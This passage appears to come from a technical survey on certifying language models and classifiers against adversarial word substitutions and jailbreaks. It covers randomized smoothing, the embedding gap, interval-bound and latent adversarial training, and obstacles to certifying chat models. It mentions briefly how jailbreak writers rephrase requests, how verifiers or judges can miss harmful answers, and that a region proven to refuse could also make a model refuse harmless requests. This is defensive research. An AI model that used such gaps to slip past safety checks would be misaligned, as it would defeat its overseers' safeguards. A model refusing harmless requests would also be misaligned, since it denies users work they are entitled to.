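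The 90% comes from a sample, so the guarantee is statistical and holds with probability $1-\alpha$. A smaller $\alpha$ requires more samples or a clearer majority. An interval certificate has no such chance of error, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

CluCERT also differs from the simplest form of this argument, in which the software hides the other words completely. If CluCERT replaces a word the attacker changed with a synonym of the new word, the attacker can still influence the copy. Because $\gamma$ is at most 1, it can only tighten the limit, not allow for this extra influence. CluCERT then discards copies outside the largest group of similar meanings, which alters the vote again. The guarantee needs further assumptions to cover these steps.

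Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. According to the 2022 paper that tested BERT, an earlier method called SAFER had to lower ordinary accuracy from 96% to 82% to gain some robustness.

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) certifies models with 7 to 8 billion parameters without a vote. The certificates cover random changes, such as typos and altered formatting, and the experiments use tasks where the first generated token is the label. These certificates are little evidence of robustness to jailbreaks, because attackers don't choose their changes at random.

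### The embedding gap

A proof about a region of vectors is useful only if the region contains the sentences the proof is meant to cover. Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between vectors and sentences the embedding gap. Most vectors correspond to no sentence, and sentences with different meanings may have vectors close together.

They studied classifiers that read a single vector for a whole sentence. One task was to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, since new laws may require a chatbot to answer truthfully. To measure how much a set of verified regions $S_1,\dots,S_l$ covers, they generated rewordings of known sentences and calculated

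$$\text{generalisability}=\frac{|V\cap(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_l)|}{|V|}$$

where $V$ is the set of the rewordings' vectors. Small balls around known sentences were easy to verify but contained few rewordings. Larger balls contained more but were harder to verify. In the extreme case, a verifier could certify every region without covering a single new sentence.

Casadio and colleagues got better results on both measures by enclosing a sentence and its rewordings in a box. They also rotated the box to follow the directions in which the vectors vary most, which leaves less empty space inside. The measure still depends on the chosen rewordings, and a rewording may change the sentence's meaning. For example, a language model turned a question about whether the user was talking to a human into one about enjoying conversation. If a verified region contains both, the proof guarantees the wrong answer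 to the second question.

The same could happen with refusals. If the region around a harmful request also contains a harmless one, a model proven to refuse everywhere in that region will refuse the harmless request too.

Jia and colleagues found a related problem with synonyms. If a model treated similar words as identical, along with the words similar to those, and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words would merge into one group, including both "good" and "terrible". Their boxes avoid this by allowing only direct neighbours of the original word. The boxes also exclude most of what a jailbreak writer does, such as adding sentences or rephrasing the whole request.

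The classifiers in Casadio and colleagues' experiments have only about 10,000 parameters. The proof does not cover the much larger transformer that turns each sentence into a vector.

### Searching for attacks inside a sound box

Two methods from image classification come close to combining latent adversarial training (LAT) with a proof. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, which uses interval propagation through the early layers to turn a region of inputs into a box of hidden activations. It then uses gradients to search for the most damaging activation in the box and trains the network on the result.

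COLT (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) works similarly but uses shapes that fit more tightly than boxes. It can train only the layers after the region under attack, so it moves the region through the network in stages. Training a four-layer network takes almost two days. TAPS also estimates how the loss would change if the sides of the box moved, which lets it train the early layers at the same time.

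In COLT and TAPS, the region provably contains the activations of every input in the original set, so it satisfies the containment condition for that set. The region used in LAT has no such proof.

The search still proves nothing. Let $M$ be the highest loss on any allowed input, $M_{\text{box}}$ the highest loss anywhere in the latent box, and $L_{\text{found}}$ the loss where the search ends. Then

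$$M\le M_{\text{box}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{found}}\le M_{\text{box}}$$

but $L_{\text{found}}$ may be above or below $M$. In the example with three words, the latent box allows $h_1=2$ and $h_2=2$, and a search there finds a score of -0.5. No point in the input box produces that state, so the failure isn't real. In a network with more layers, the search could also stop too early and miss a real failure.

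Mao and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits using the interval bound, the search, or a combination of the two, then tried to certify each image with a separate verifier. The certification results depended heavily on the verifier.

| Training loss | Under attack | Certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound only | 93.4% | 93.2% | 2.3 s |
| Combination, best certified result | 94.0% | 93.6% | 6.9 s |
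| Search in the box only | 94.5% | 17.5% | 817 s |

The last network was so slow to verify that its figures cover only part of the test set. It withstood attacks about as well as the others, but the verifier could prove that it was robust for fewer than one image in five, though the rest may well be safe. The other two networks were easier to verify because their losses included an interval bound.

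A similar method for a language model could start with a box containing the allowed word substitutions and propagate it through the first few layers. This would give LAT a region known to contain the activations from every allowed substitution, which would be useful as long as the box stayed small enough.

### Obstacles to certifying a chat model

Depth is the most immediate obstacle because each layer can loosen the bounds further. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so if each one doubled the width of the bounds relative to the true range, the final bounds would be about four billion times too wide. Training can reduce this looseness, as it did for Jia and colleagues, but their networks were tiny and lost accuracy. They left open whether interval bounds could be informative for models that produce text, such as translation systems.

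The length of a chat model's answers is another obstacle. If prompts in a region can lead to two different first tokens, the verifier has to follow both. Two possibilities at each of 100 steps give about $10^{30}$ answers. A developer could avoid this by certifying only that the first token begins a refusal, but the model might still go on to comply. Chat models also usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so even a single prompt can have many answers.

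Defining failure is another difficulty. A verifier could in principle treat a model and an automated judge as one large network and prove that the judge never flags an answer. That would not rule out harmful answers, because judges fail to flag some of them. Certifying a small classifier that screens prompts is more realistic, because its output is a single label. Someone would still have to specify which prompts belong in the region and label them correctly.

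Provable repair of transformers faces the same limits. Softmax rules out exact polytope repair, but Chi and colleagues train patches on a verifier's bound, and this method could in principle use the bounds developed for attention. For word substitutions, software could also easily decide when to apply the patch by checking each word against a list. But the patch can be certified only if the bound through the whole network is tight enough. Verifiers had handled million-parameter transformers by 2021, which gives a rough idea of the scale at which this might work. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* also works with small language models.
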